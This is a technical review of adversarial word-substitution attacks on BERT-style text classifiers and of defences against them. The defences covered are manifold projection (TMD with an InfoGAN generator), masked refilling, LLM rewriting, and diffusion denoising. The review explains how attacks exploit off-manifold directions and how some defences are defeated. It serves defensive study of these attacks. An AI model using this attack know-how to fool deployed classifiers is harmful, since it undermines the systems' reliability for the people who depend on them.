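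Fine-tuning on two labels probably pulls the embeddings into two groups with few reviews in between. Suppose that positive reviews are near 10 on some axis, negative reviews are near −10, and the boundary is at 0. BERT-Attack might move a positive review to −1 and stop there because the label has changed, leaving the embedding 9 units from the nearest group. Replacing words with random synonyms might move the same review only to 9.5. The adversarial review would be much farther from the learned manifold, as in Nguyen and Luu's plot, even though it had moved straight from one group toward the other. A sincere review with mixed opinions could be in the same place.

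This argument is based on the experiment's design, and Nguyen and Luu did not measure the effect. If it is right, the defence would fail in this case, because the embedding at −1 is closer to the negative group and projection would move it there, leaving the answer wrong.

The best control would compare adversarial reviews with unaltered reviews to which the classifier gives the same probabilities. If the adversarial reviews were still farther from the manifold, closeness to the decision boundary could not explain the difference. Failed attacks would be another comparison, but BERT-Attack rarely fails against BERT, so there are too few of them. Researchers could instead use the intermediate versions of each review, after some replacements but before the label changes.

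The random versions would also be a stricter control if they replaced the same words as BERT-Attack, choosing at random from the same candidates. BERT-Attack targets the most influential words, and its replacements need not be synonyms.

### How far adversarial texts stray in each layer

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, used a simpler manifold, and their test is less vulnerable to this objection. They wanted to know which layer to perturb when training a model to resist attacks. At each layer, they approximated the manifold by the flat space along the $k$ principal directions of the natural embeddings. If $h$ is a normalised embedding and the columns of the matrix $U$ are these directions, the *projection error* is

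$$e = h - UU^{\mathsf T}h$$

The length of $e$ is the distance from the embedding to the flat space.

In BERT and RoBERTa, the average projection error of texts altered by TextFooler rose steadily with depth on IMDB, Yelp reviews and news articles. In three left-to-right language models and three image classifiers, the error was instead highest in the early layers.

A flat space that contains both groups of reviews also contains every point on the line joining them. The embedding at −1 in the example above is on that line, so its projection error is zero. Closeness to the boundary alone should therefore not produce a large error if the direction separating the labels is one of the $k$ directions kept. Fine-tuning makes this likely, because the embeddings then vary greatly along that direction.

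However, Altinisik and colleagues did not use random synonym replacement as a control, so ordinary word replacement could account for some of the projection error. Nguyen and Luu's experiment makes it unlikely that word replacement alone moves embeddings off the manifold, and the projection errors suggest that adversarial texts do more than cross the gap between two groups, but neither experiment alone rules out both explanations.

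The rise with depth may also have a simpler cause. BERT's CLS vector is identical for all texts at the input and gains information about the words only gradually, so replacing a word has little effect on it in the early layers. Altinisik and colleagues use this gradual change to explain why the error in most of the image and left-to-right models peaks slightly after the first layer. It cannot fully explain the rise in BERT, because two of the image models also use a CLS token and their error is lower in the late layers.

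The results for left-to-right models are harder to compare with those for BERT. The attack on these models was GCG, which adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. Altinisik and colleagues estimated the manifold from a different collection, HelpSteer, so the adversarial inputs could differ from the natural ones in topic as well as in the added string. They also measured the last token's vector. If the added string ends the input, that token is part of the attack, and its vector may be unusual even before the model processes any context.

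Altinisik and colleagues attribute the different patterns to intrinsic dimension. The relative dimension, which is TwoNN's estimate divided by the number of coordinates, fell with depth in BERT and RoBERTa and rose in the other models. Adversarial examples were therefore generally farther from the manifold where its relative dimension was low, as we would expect for random displacements. For BERT's CLS vectors of IMDB reviews, the type of embedding that TMD projects, the relative dimension was lowest in the final layers. But Schulte and Rügamer's objections to comparing TwoNN estimates across layers apply here too.

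### Local dimension as a warning sign

We can also look for off-manifold texts without learning a manifold, by estimating the dimension around a single embedding. Suppose an embedding on a flat manifold has neighbours 5 and 10 units away. If an attack moves it 20 units perpendicular to the manifold, the distances become $\sqrt{5^2+20^2} \approx 20.6$ and $\sqrt{10^2+20^2} \approx 22.4$. Their ratio falls from 2 to 1.08, which raises the maximum-likelihood estimate of the local dimension. An unusually high estimate may therefore reveal an adversarial example.

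*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) introduced this signal for images. According to the summary in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 examples were enough to distinguish adversarial from ordinary inputs.

*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) adapted the method to text and introduced a second detector that uses several measures of distance. The two detectors gave the best results at the time against attacks on characters, words and phrases in IMDB reviews, and against attacks on words and phrases in MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These results show that adversarial texts also have unusual embeddings under attacks and on a task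 that Nguyen and Luu's distance test did not cover.

A high estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality doesn't show that adversarial texts are off the manifold. An embedding in the gap between two groups can also have neighbours at nearly equal distances, so the estimate may be high just because the text is near the boundary between them. A result for images fits this explanation. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) reports that the estimate fails to detect adversarial images that an attacker designed against a different model and altered until that model was highly confident in the wrong answer. Such images are probably well past the boundary, though the change of model may also have contributed to the failure.

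The signal also depends on which vectors we compare. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that neither the average local dimension of the words within a prompt nor the dimension of the prompt's whole token cloud separated adversarial prompts from harmless ones. The paper instead proposes a measure for entire prompts. This makes sense if an attack changes a text's position relative to other texts, because the shape of the text's own token cloud may not reveal that change.

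### Texts that fool one model but not another

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, also related attacks to dimension, but they varied the ambient dimension. They trained ten recurrent classifiers, an older type of model, on IMDB reviews, using word vectors with between 100 and 1,100 coordinates. They then attacked each classifier with a method similar to TextFooler and tested all ten on the altered reviews.

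The attacked classifier's accuracy fell to between 22% and 33%. Classifiers with a different number of coordinates still got 68% to 86% of the same reviews right, compared with 91% to 95% of unaltered reviews. The difference was much smaller for tweets, where the attacked classifiers got 56% to 67% right and the others got 65% to 75%.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that an attack works well only on a model with the same embedding dimension as the one it was designed against. But their classifiers were also trained separately, and an attack might transfer just as poorly to a second classifier with the same embedding dimension. Their results don't include that comparison, and they provide no evidence about intrinsic dimension.

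On IMDB, most of the damage from the altered reviews was specific to the classifier under attack, whereas we might expect all the classifiers to do worse if the reviews were strange as pieces of writing. An adversarial review may therefore be off the manifold in one model's embedding space but among ordinary reviews in another's.

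## How does projection onto a learned manifold protect a text classifier?

The protection a text classifier gets from projection depends on the direction in which an attack moves the embedding and on how strongly the classifier responds to changes in that direction. TMD learns the manifold from examples and can only approximate the projection, and its results depend heavily on how it does both.

### What projection removes

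Projecting onto a flat 20-dimensional manifold in a 768-dimensional space shortens a random displacement to about one-sixth of its length. About two-thirds of such displacements keep between 13% and 18% of their length.

However, an attacker chooses directions deliberately. If a displacement of 10 units has components of 6 units along the manifold and 8 perpendicular to it, projection leaves the 6. If the attacker finds a direction that runs entirely along the manifold, all 10 units remain and the attack works as well as it would without the defence.

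A linear classifier gives $t$ the score $f(t) = w \cdot t + b$, where a positive score means a positive review. The best possible attack is the shortest displacement that changes the label, which runs parallel to $w$ and has length $|f(t)|/|w|$. If the defender projects first, a displacement changes the score only through $Pw$, the part of $w$ along the manifold. The shortest successful displacement then has length $|f(t)|/|Pw|$, which is longer by a factor of $|w|/|Pw|$.

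*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gives this factor as about $\sqrt{d/m}$ for an attacker who can move only within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. For 20 dimensions out of 768, that is 6.2. But the manifold of reviews is not random relative to the classifier, because training aligns $w$ with the directions in which positive and negative reviews differ. If $w$ has length 1 and its part along the manifold has length 0.6, the factor is only 1.7. If $w$ lies entirely along the manifold, the factor is 1 and projection gives no protection.

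### Why classifiers respond to directions that the data do not use

Projection is useful only if the classifier responds to movement off the manifold. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) explains how ordinary training can produce this response. The paper studies two-layer networks whose training data lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the weights in directions perpendicular to the subspace keep their random initial values. These weights have no effect on natural data, but they make the output sensitive to perpendicular movement.

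With high probability, the output changes per unit of perpendicular movement by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2d}}$$

where $\ell$ of the $d$ directions are perpendicular to the data and $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active. With half the neurons active and 748 of 768 directions perpendicular, this is 0.49. With only 20 perpendicular directions, it would be 0.08. A low intrinsic dimension thus leaves an undefended classifier more exposed, but it also lets projection remove more of an attack.

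A large rate of change doesn't guarantee that a short displacement will change the label. Melamed and colleagues prove that such a displacement exists, but their proof applies only when the perpendicular directions greatly outnumber the neurons. With 748 such directions, the proof covers networks of at most three neurons, so the evidence for realistic networks is experimental. They also found that smaller initial weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the network more robust. A defender could therefore address part of the problem during training instead of projecting afterwards.

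Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute this explanation. They argue that if training continues long enough, the trained weights grow until the leftover random ones no longer matter. In their model, each cluster of data has a small random shift off the manifold, and the network learns weights that respond to these shifts. These weights act like harmless constants on natural data, but an attacker can exploit them. The attacker needs a smaller displacement as the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows. Both explanations give a defender reason to remove the perpendicular part, but both concern two-layer networks, not fine-tuned transformers.

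Experiments on images support this approach. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) projects images onto a low-dimensional approximation of the manifold before classifying them. On CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, the classifier with the projection provably resisted changes perpendicular to the manifold that classifiers without it were vulnerable to.

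A learned model can also remove the part of a change that points away from the manifold. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) describes an experiment with a generative model that gradually turns random noise into handwritten digits. Eight random changes to the starting noise all led to valid digits, which differed mainly along the edges of the strokes. The process had shrunk the part of each change perpendicular to the manifold and left the movement along it.

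Projection does not remove movement along the manifold, which requires a different defence. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026), for instance, tests a classifier's answer under random noise that is largest in the directions where neighbouring examples vary most.

### Three designs for images

Projection defences began with images. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trains an autoencoder to move slightly altered images back towards natural ones, and adds detectors that reject images too far from natural ones to repair. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) goes through an image value by value and replaces each with the most probable one within a fixed distance, according to a model of natural images. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains a generator on natural images, searches its possible outputs for the one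 closest to the input, and classifies that output instead. The search starts from several random points and improves each by gradient descent, taking small steps that bring the output closer to the input.

These defences worked well against attackers who didn't take them into account. PixelDefend, for example, raised accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70%. But an attacker who knew MagNet's parameters could defeat it completely.

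TMD applies the Defense-GAN design to embeddings. It replaces the embedding of the incoming text with a generated one and classifies that instead. It has no equivalent of MagNet's detectors or PixelDefend's distance limit, so it replaces even embeddings that are far from anything the generator can produce.

### Training a generator on embeddings

TMD protects an existing classifier without changing its weights. Nguyen and Luu count this as an advantage over adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation. They ran the training texts through the fine-tuned language model and stored one vector $t$ for each text. This was the CLS vector for BERT and RoBERTa and the last token's vector for XLNet.

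The experiments used film reviews from IMDB, Yelp reviews, and AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. The articles were cut off at 128 tokens and the reviews at 256. The average IMDB review has 314 words, so a typical one loses its ending. If the attacker's 10% limit on replacements applies to the whole review, the attacker can use the entire allowance on the part that remains.

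The rest of the method works only with the stored vectors. It uses a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which consists of two competing networks. The generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ into an artificial embedding $\hat t$. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an embedding is natural. Training adjusts $D$ to increase the following quantity and $G$ to decrease it:

$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\log D(t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat t}\left[\log\left(1 - D(\hat t)\right)\right]$$

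The first average is over natural embeddings and the second is over artificial ones. If training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two kinds, and the set of all possible outputs of $G$ serves as the learned manifold.

### Why the manifold needs separate pieces

An ordinary GAN draws $z$ from a normal distribution, whose possible values form a single connected space. A continuous generator therefore can't cover separate pieces without also producing points between them, as Brown and colleagues proved for image generators. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) illustrates this with data made up of two numbers, +2 and −2. If $z$ is uniform between −1 and 1, a continuous generator that outputs both numbers must also output every value between them.

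A steeper generator produces fewer of these unwanted values but can't eliminate them. If its slope never exceeds 20, its input must change by at least 0.2 for its output to rise from −2 to 2. The input interval has length 2, so at least 10% of the outputs fall in the gap.

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) proved a similar limit in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* for normally distributed $z$ and two equally common pieces. If the generator can stretch distances by a factor of at most $L$, and the gap between the pieces is $L/4$ wide, at most about 90% of the outputs can lie on the pieces. They also showed that for a fixed generator covering every piece, this share tends to zero as the number of pieces grows.

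In a defence, points in the gap can cause more than a small loss of quality. Suppose again that positive reviews lie near 10 on some axis, negative reviews lie near −10, and an attack has moved a positive review to −1. A connected generator can produce an embedding at or near −1, so the search may return almost the same point, and the classifier would then repeat its mistake. If the generator had two separate pieces, the search would have to move the embedding to one group or the other. The defence could still choose the wrong group, but it would have a chance of restoring the right answer.

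### A code for the piece and a vector for the position

TMD creates separate pieces by using InfoGAN (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016), a type of GAN. Its generator takes a discrete code $c$ with $K$ possible values, which selects a piece, and a continuous vector $z$, which selects a position within that piece. Because $c$ is discrete, the outputs for different codes don't have to be connected.

The generator could satisfy the discriminator while ignoring $c$. InfoGAN prevents this by rewarding mutual information, which measures how much an output reveals about the code that produced it:

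$$I(c;\hat t) = H(c) - H(c \mid \hat t)$$

Here $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the code before we see the output, and $H(c \mid \hat t)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 50 equally likely codes, the mutual information is 0 if the output does not depend on the code, and $\log 50$, or about 3.9, if the code can always be determined from the output.

Computing $H(c \mid \hat t)$ directly would require the true probability of each code given an output. InfoGAN therefore trains an auxiliary network $Q$ to estimate these probabilities and maximises

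$$L_I(G,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\hat t}\left[\log Q(c \mid \hat t)\right]$$

This is at most 0, and reaches 0 only if $Q$ always assigns probability 1 to the correct code. Adding $H(c)$ to it gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Training adjusts both $Q$ and $G$ to increase this bound, so the generator learns to produce recognisably different outputs for different codes.

Chen and colleagues showed that such codes can correspond to real categories. They trained InfoGAN on unlabeled handwritten digits and gave it ten possible codes. After they matched each code to a digit, the codes classified digits with an error rate of 5%. In a GAN without the mutual-information term, changing the code had no clear effect.

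However, high mutual information doesn't guarantee that the pieces are disconnected. Even if two pieces touched, $Q$ could still predict the code correctly for nearly every output.

### Learning how common each piece is

The original InfoGAN makes all codes equally likely, but a defender doesn't know how many pieces the natural embeddings form, or how many texts belong to each. TMD therefore also learns a probability $r_i$ for each code. After applying $Q$ to the natural embeddings, it adjusts the probabilities to reduce the cross-entropy

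$$L_P(r) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[H(Q(c \mid t),\, r)\right]$$

which is smallest when $r$ equals the average of $Q$'s estimates. If $Q$ is always certain, and assigns 70% of the reviews to one piece, 30% to another and none to a third, the best probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The unused third piece then disappears. The full training objective is

$$\min_{G,Q,r}\ \max_{D}\ V(D,G) - \lambda L_I(G,Q) + L_P(r)$$

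where $\lambda$ controls the weight of the mutual-information term.

Khayatkhoei and colleagues had already used this way of learning the probabilities, with a separate generator for each piece. They warned that early in training, when the generators' outputs are still nearly random, this method can eliminate pieces before their generators have learned anything. To prevent this, they added a term that keeps the probabilities nearly equal at first and gradually fades, but TMD's objective has no such term.

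This part of TMD may matter little in practice. Nguyen and Luu chose a learning rate of zero for the probabilities for BERT on all three datasets and for RoBERTa on IMDB, so the probabilities never moved from their starting values in those experiments. They also report that this learning rate, the number of codes and the size of $z$ had little effect on robustness, whereas the learning rates of the two competing networks mattered most.

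For BERT on IMDB, TMD uses 50 codes and a vector $z$ with 40 coordinates. One caption in the paper's appendix swaps the two symbols, which would mean 40 codes and 50 coordinates. A learned piece of the manifold can't have more dimensions than $z$ has coordinates, so each piece has at most 40. If TMD projected exactly onto a flat 40-dimensional piece, a random displacement would keep about 23% of its length.

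### Projecting a new text

When a new text arrives, the language model computes its embedding $t$, and $Q$ chooses the piece $c_t$ to which the embedding most likely belongs. TMD then draws $k$ random values of $z$, generates an embedding from each, and keeps the one closest to $t$:

$$\hat t = G(z^*, c_t), \qquad z^* = \underset{z \in \{z_1,\dots,z_k\}}{\arg\min}\ |G(z, c_t) - t|$$

The original classifier labels $\hat t$ instead of $t$.

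This is a much looser operation than nearest-point projection. Suppose that some vector with 40 coordinates would reproduce the embedding perfectly, and that both this vector and the draws come from a standard normal distribution. A typical draw is then about 8.9 units from the vector, and the closest of 1,000 draws is still about 6.3 units away. Distances between values of $z$ don't necessarily match distances between embeddings, since some coordinates may barely affect the generator's output. But unless that is true of most coordinates, TMD will return a plausible embedding from the same piece rather than the piece's closest point to $t$.

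A sentiment classifier only has to label a review as positive or negative, so it may be enough to replace the review's embedding with that of a broadly similar review, which usually has the same label. This would also explain why TMD hardly affects clean accuracy, which for BERT on IMDB was 92.15% without the defence and 92.17% with it.

The defence then depends heavily on which piece $Q$ chooses. If $Q$ assigns an altered positive review to a piece that contains only negative reviews, no value of $z$ can correct the mistake. $Q$ is itself a neural network, trained on generated embeddings to recognise codes, so an adversarial embedding may be unlike anything in that training. Nguyen and Luu don't report how closely the pieces match the labels or how often an attack changes the chosen piece.

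To measure how much the position within a piece contributes, we could give each new text the most common label among the natural training reviews in its assigned piece. If this were about as accurate under attack as TMD, most of the protection would come from $Q$, and the search over $z$ would be nearly redundant.

### Which parts of the method matter

Nguyen and Luu tested the need for separate pieces by replacing InfoGAN with DCGAN, which has a similar structure but a connected set of outputs. They measured accuracy on IMDB under BERT-Attack:

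| Model | No defence | TMD with a connected generator | TMD with separate pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.0% | 4.3% | 33.7% |
| RoBERTa | 0.1% | 2.9% | 51.6% |
| XLNet | 1.4% | 4.0% | 19.2% |

With a connected generator, the defence gave almost no protection. (For XLNet with separate pieces, the main results list 21.3% instead of 19.2%, and the difference is unexplained.) Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points in all three models, so testing only on unaltered reviews would not have revealed the problem.

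This fits the explanation that a connected generator can reproduce adversarial embeddings in the gaps between groups. But removing the discrete code also removed $Q$'s role in choosing a piece. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the InfoGAN generator and searching all the pieces for the closest match instead of relying on $Q$. If accuracy under attack collapsed, separate pieces would not be enough to protect the classifier without $Q$'s choice.

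In all three models, robustness peaks at an intermediate number of draws, $k$, so the most accurate projection onto the learned manifold is not the best defence. With too few draws, the generated embedding matches the original poorly. Nguyen and Luu attribute the slight loss of robustness from too many draws to improbable values of $z$. Another possible explanation is that a closer match reproduces more of the attacker's displacement, particularly the part that runs along the manifold.

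The comparison with Defense-GAN's search method gave a similar result. For BERT on IMDB, Nguyen and Luu took the same kind of random draws and adjusted each with ten steps of gradient descent. Accuracy under BERT-Attack was 26.5%, 33.1%, 30.6% or 31.2%, depending on the step size, compared with 33.7% for random draws alone. If each figure comes from 1,000 reviews, as the main results do, its standard error is about 1.5 points. The largest step size clearly reduced accuracy, and the best of the four was indistinguishable from random draws. Gradient descent therefore takes extra time without improving the defence.

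### The results reported in 2022

Nguyen and Luu presented TMD in December 2022. They measured clean accuracy on the full test sets and accuracy under three attacks (PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack) on 1,000 random test texts. Researchers have since reported higher scores for later methods.

All three datasets had the same limits on the number of candidates and on similarity, but the attacker could replace up to 30% of the words in AG News and only 10% in IMDB and Yelp. At the average text lengths, this allows about 16 replacements in a news article, 31 in an IMDB review and 18 in a Yelp review. The attacker could query the model at most 50 times per word, or about 2,650 times for an average article and 15,700 times for an average IMDB review.

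Nguyen and Luu compared TMD with three earlier defences. ASCC and DNE train the classifier on adversarial mixtures of synonyms. SAFER makes copies of a text with random synonyms swapped in and chooses a label based on the labels of all the copies. The table below gives the average accuracy under the three attacks, calculated from their results.

| Dataset | Model | No defence | Best earlier defence | TMD |
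|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 35.4% | 40.0% (DNE) | 58.4% |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 41.0% | 53.0% (DNE) | 59.7% |
| AG News | XLNet | 33.4% | 43.8% (DNE) | 59.2% |
| IMDB | BERT | 3.3% | 37.1% (SAFER) | 38.9% |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 1.8% | 46.8% (SAFER) | 59.6% |
| IMDB | XLNet | 3.6% | 34.2% (DNE) | 28.2% |
| Yelp | BERT | 9.0% | 36.1% (DNE) | 35.4% |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 22.0% | 60.6% (SAFER) | 63.6% |
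| Yelp | XLNet | 16.4% | 49.9% (DNE) | 59.1% |

For BERT on AG News, the paper reports an average gain of 23.03%, which is the difference in percentage points between TMD (58.4) and the undefended model (35.4). TMD's lead over DNE, the best earlier defence in that test, was 18.4 points. For RoBERTa on AG News, the corresponding figures are 18.6 and 6.7 points.

TMD did best in 23 of the 27 combinations of dataset, model and attack. In seven of these, its lead was less than four points, which could be due to chance with two independent samples of 1,000 texts. DNE did best in three of the other four combinations. For BERT on Yelp under BERT-Attack, it kept 43.8% accuracy, compared with 28.6% for TMD. For XLNet on IMDB, it led TMD by 42.9% to 25.3% under PWWS and by 26.6% to 21.3% under BERT-Attack. SAFER narrowly led TMD for BERT on IMDB under PWWS, by 41.4% to 38.7%.

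The quality of the learned manifold doesn't obviously explain these exceptions. XLNet's reconstruction loss on IMDB was 4.7, compared with 17.7 for RoBERTa, yet TMD protected RoBERTa more than twice as well. This comparison is rough because the two models' embeddings may differ in scale.

Projection lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.23 points for the models in the table, whereas ASCC lowered BERT's clean accuracy by about 3 to 4 points on each dataset.

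Nguyen and Luu also tested larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, whose embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, and used a larger generator. On IMDB, TMD raised average accuracy under attack from 22.3% to 50.8% for BERT-large and from 15.9% to 69.0% for RoBERTa-large.

The results for BERT-large on AG News were much weaker. Clean accuracy fell from 94.59% to 92.83%. Accuracy rose only from 26.2% to 30.0% under BERT-Attack and from 20.8% to 30.5% under TextFooler. The gain under PWWS was larger, from 30.3% to 56.4%. With TMD, the large model was less robust than the smaller one under all three attacks. Since clean accuracy fell, replacing the embeddings of ordinary articles must sometimes have made a correct answer wrong. The generator may therefore have learned this manifold poorly, although Nguyen and Luu don't report a reconstruction loss that would confirm it.

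TMD roughly doubles classification time. BERT took 27.21 seconds to classify 1,000 IMDB reviews without a defence and 56.19 seconds with TMD, or about 29 milliseconds more per review. DNE took 59.77 seconds and ASCC took 460.76. SAFER took 27.07 seconds, no longer than the undefended model, so its time almost certainly doesn't include classifying several copies of each review.

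## In what other ways have defences used the same idea?

TMD corrects one vector per text, just before the classifier's final step. A defender can also intervene earlier, by changing the words or the vectors of all the tokens. Other defences leave the text unchanged and either reject it or train the classifier to tolerate displaced embeddings. Several of these defences have higher reported accuracy under attack than TMD, often on the same datasets. Some of the papers attribute the gains to the manifold, but a simpler explanation often fits the results too.

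### Masking words and filling them in again

BERT was trained to predict hidden words, so it can fill gaps in a text with natural wording. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) uses this ability to repair altered texts. The defence makes ten copies of the input, replaces random words in each copy with a mask token, and inserts extra masks at random places. BERT fills in the masks, and the defence then classifies every copy and averages the probabilities. The masks correspond to the noise that similar defences add to images before cleaning them. The method assumes that BERT's predictions lead back towards natural text, and has no explicit model of the manifold.

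On IMDB, TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT classifier to 20.4% accuracy when it could try 12 candidates per word, and to 2.8% with 50 candidates. The defence raised these figures to 81.5% and 51.0%. The gain on AG News was smaller, from 19.4% to 34.9% with 50 candidates.

These results come from a version in which one model both fills the gaps and classifies the text, after training on both tasks with small adversarial disturbances. Li, Song and Qiu also tested simpler versions on 100 IMDB reviews, with 12 candidates per word. When an ordinary BERT filled the gaps, accuracy rose from 10% to 20% with a single random copy of each review, and to 72% when the defence averaged several. The specially trained model reached 63% with one copy and 86% with several. With an ordinary BERT, most of the protection therefore comes from combining copies.

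The refilled texts are often far from natural. In one published example, an attack on the defended classifier produced a review containing the phrase "general sense to knows that oils can not last endless". All four refilled copies shown kept "knows" and "oils", and three kept "endless". The classifier still gave every copy the correct label, with probabilities between 76% and 81%.

Random refilling can work without restoring the original text because many attacks are fragile. Suppose an attack depends on three substitutions and each copy hides 30% of the words. Only about 3% of the copies lose all three, but 66% lose at least one. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so losing one substitution may be enough to restore the right answer. Refilling could have this effect even if it brought the text no closer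 to the manifold.

### How much depends on the voting rule

*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) develops the method further. It makes 11 copies of the input and masks 30% of the words in each. One model fills in the masked words, and a separate model classifies the results. The defence fine-tunes the filling model on ordinary texts from the same dataset and needs no adversarial training.

They also compared three ways of combining the copies' answers. The table shows accuracy on AG News under TextFooler with 50 candidates per word, where an undefended BERT scored 16.5%.

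| What the defence returns | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The average of the copies' probabilities | 53.5% |
| The share of copies that chose each label | 69.3% |
| Probability 1 for the label with the most votes | 84.0% |

All three rows use the same purification and have the same clean accuracy, 95.6%, so the voting rule alone accounts for about 30 points. TextFooler chooses words by how far they lower the probability of the correct label. If the defence reports that probability as 1 until the label changes, the scores don't show which substitutions are helping the attack. Much of the protection therefore comes from withholding information, which is unrelated to the manifold.

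MaskPure also works against DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words instead of replacing them. The defence raised accuracy on AG News under this attack from 37.1% to 87.8%.

Gietz and Kalita also derive a guarantee against any attack that changes at most a certain number of words. If the masks hide every changed word, the altered text and the original give the same masked copy, and so the same answer. The guaranteed share of correct copies is the probability that a random copy hides all the changed words and gets the right label. For one changed word, this can't exceed the masking rate, so a guaranteed majority requires masking more than half the text. Yet Gietz and Kalita list a guarantee of one changed word for masking rates as low as 10%, which does not follow from their formula. Their largest listed guarantee covers only two changed words for the median article, whereas the attacks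 on TMD could change about 16.

### Rewriting the whole text

A large language model can rewrite a text without masking any of it. In *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024), Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues gave altered news articles to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and classified the rewritten versions with BERT. With their main prompt, BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack with 50 candidates was 81.3%.

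That prompt contained the correct label, which a real defender wouldn't know, and asked for a sentence that the classifier would assign to it. Without the instruction to correct the label, accuracy was 78%. Moraffah and colleagues take this as evidence that the method also works when the label is unknown, but they describe removing only the instruction, so the label itself may still have been in the prompt. A plain request for a paraphrase gave 52.7% accuracy, which is the safest estimate of what a defender could achieve with this model.

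Even this estimate comes from an easier test than the one used for MaskPure. Moraffah and colleagues produced texts that fooled the undefended classifier and then rewrote them, so the attack could not adapt to the rewriting. In the MaskPure tests, TextFooler searched for texts that fooled the defended classifier.

The rewriting defence assumes that a language model's output is natural text, and the model's sentences are more fluent than BERT's refilled copies. But the rewrite can keep the attacker's words. In one article about an email scam, TextFooler had turned a police force's "fraud squad chief" into a "hoax battalion leiter". GPT-3.5 kept that phrase when it rewrote the article, yet the classifier again chose the right category, with a probability of 98.4%.

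### Removing noise from the hidden states

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds one transformer layer between BERT and the classifier, and trains it to remove random noise from BERT's hidden states, the vectors that BERT's final layer produces for each token in a text. Diffusion models use the same principle to generate images by gradually removing noise.

During training, they take the hidden states $h$ of an unaltered text, choose a random step number $t$, and mix in normally distributed noise $\epsilon$:

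$$h_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,h + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 at the first step and shrinks as $t$ grows, so later steps contain more noise. The extra layer receives $h_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$, while BERT and the classifier stay fixed.

For a new text, the defence makes ten copies of the hidden states and adds a different sample of noise to each, at the level of step 1. It then applies five denoising steps to every copy, counting down from $t = 5$:

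$$h_{t-1} = \frac{h_t - c_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\alpha_t$ is the ratio $\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. The factor $c_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ sets how much of the predicted noise to remove at each step, and $\sigma_t z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The classifier labels the average of the ten results.

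The denoising layer therefore treats the copies as containing five steps of noise, although the defence has added only one. On AG News, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate. If the noise increases linearly over the 30 training steps, five steps would give a standard deviation of about 0.086. The defence relies on the attacker's displacement making up part of the difference, and on the layer removing it along with the random noise. This is plausible for the part of a displacement that leads away from natural hidden states, but the part that leads towards the hidden states of another natural text would not resemble noise.

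The main experiments add the denoising layer to a BERT classifier trained with FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training that perturbs the token input embeddings. On AG News, the layer raised accuracy from 54.7% to 84.5% under TextFooler and from 44.6% to 84.6% under BERT-Attack. On IMDB, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 82.1% and from 40.6% to 84.0%, respectively. Accuracy on unaltered text barely changed. TMD, tested with the same limits on the attacker, scored 50.0% and 55.2% on AG News. DiffuseDef kept about 80% accuracy on AG News even without adversarial training, so FreeLB++ does not explain its lead.

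Li and colleagues then removed other parts of the method. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 84.5% to 64.2% without averaging, and to 57.1% with averaging but no denoising, which is little better than FreeLB++ alone. Averaging and denoising each depend on the other for most of their effect.

DiffuseDef brings adversarial texts only slightly closer to their originals. The average distance between the hidden states of a clean text and its altered version was 12.53 with FreeLB++ and 10.66 with DiffuseDef, or 15% less. A small correction may be enough for texts that are barely across the classifier's decision boundary. Li and colleagues also suggest that random noise makes the classifier's scores uncertain, which hinders the search for vulnerable words. But averaging ten copies made the defence stronger, even though it should reduce that uncertainty.

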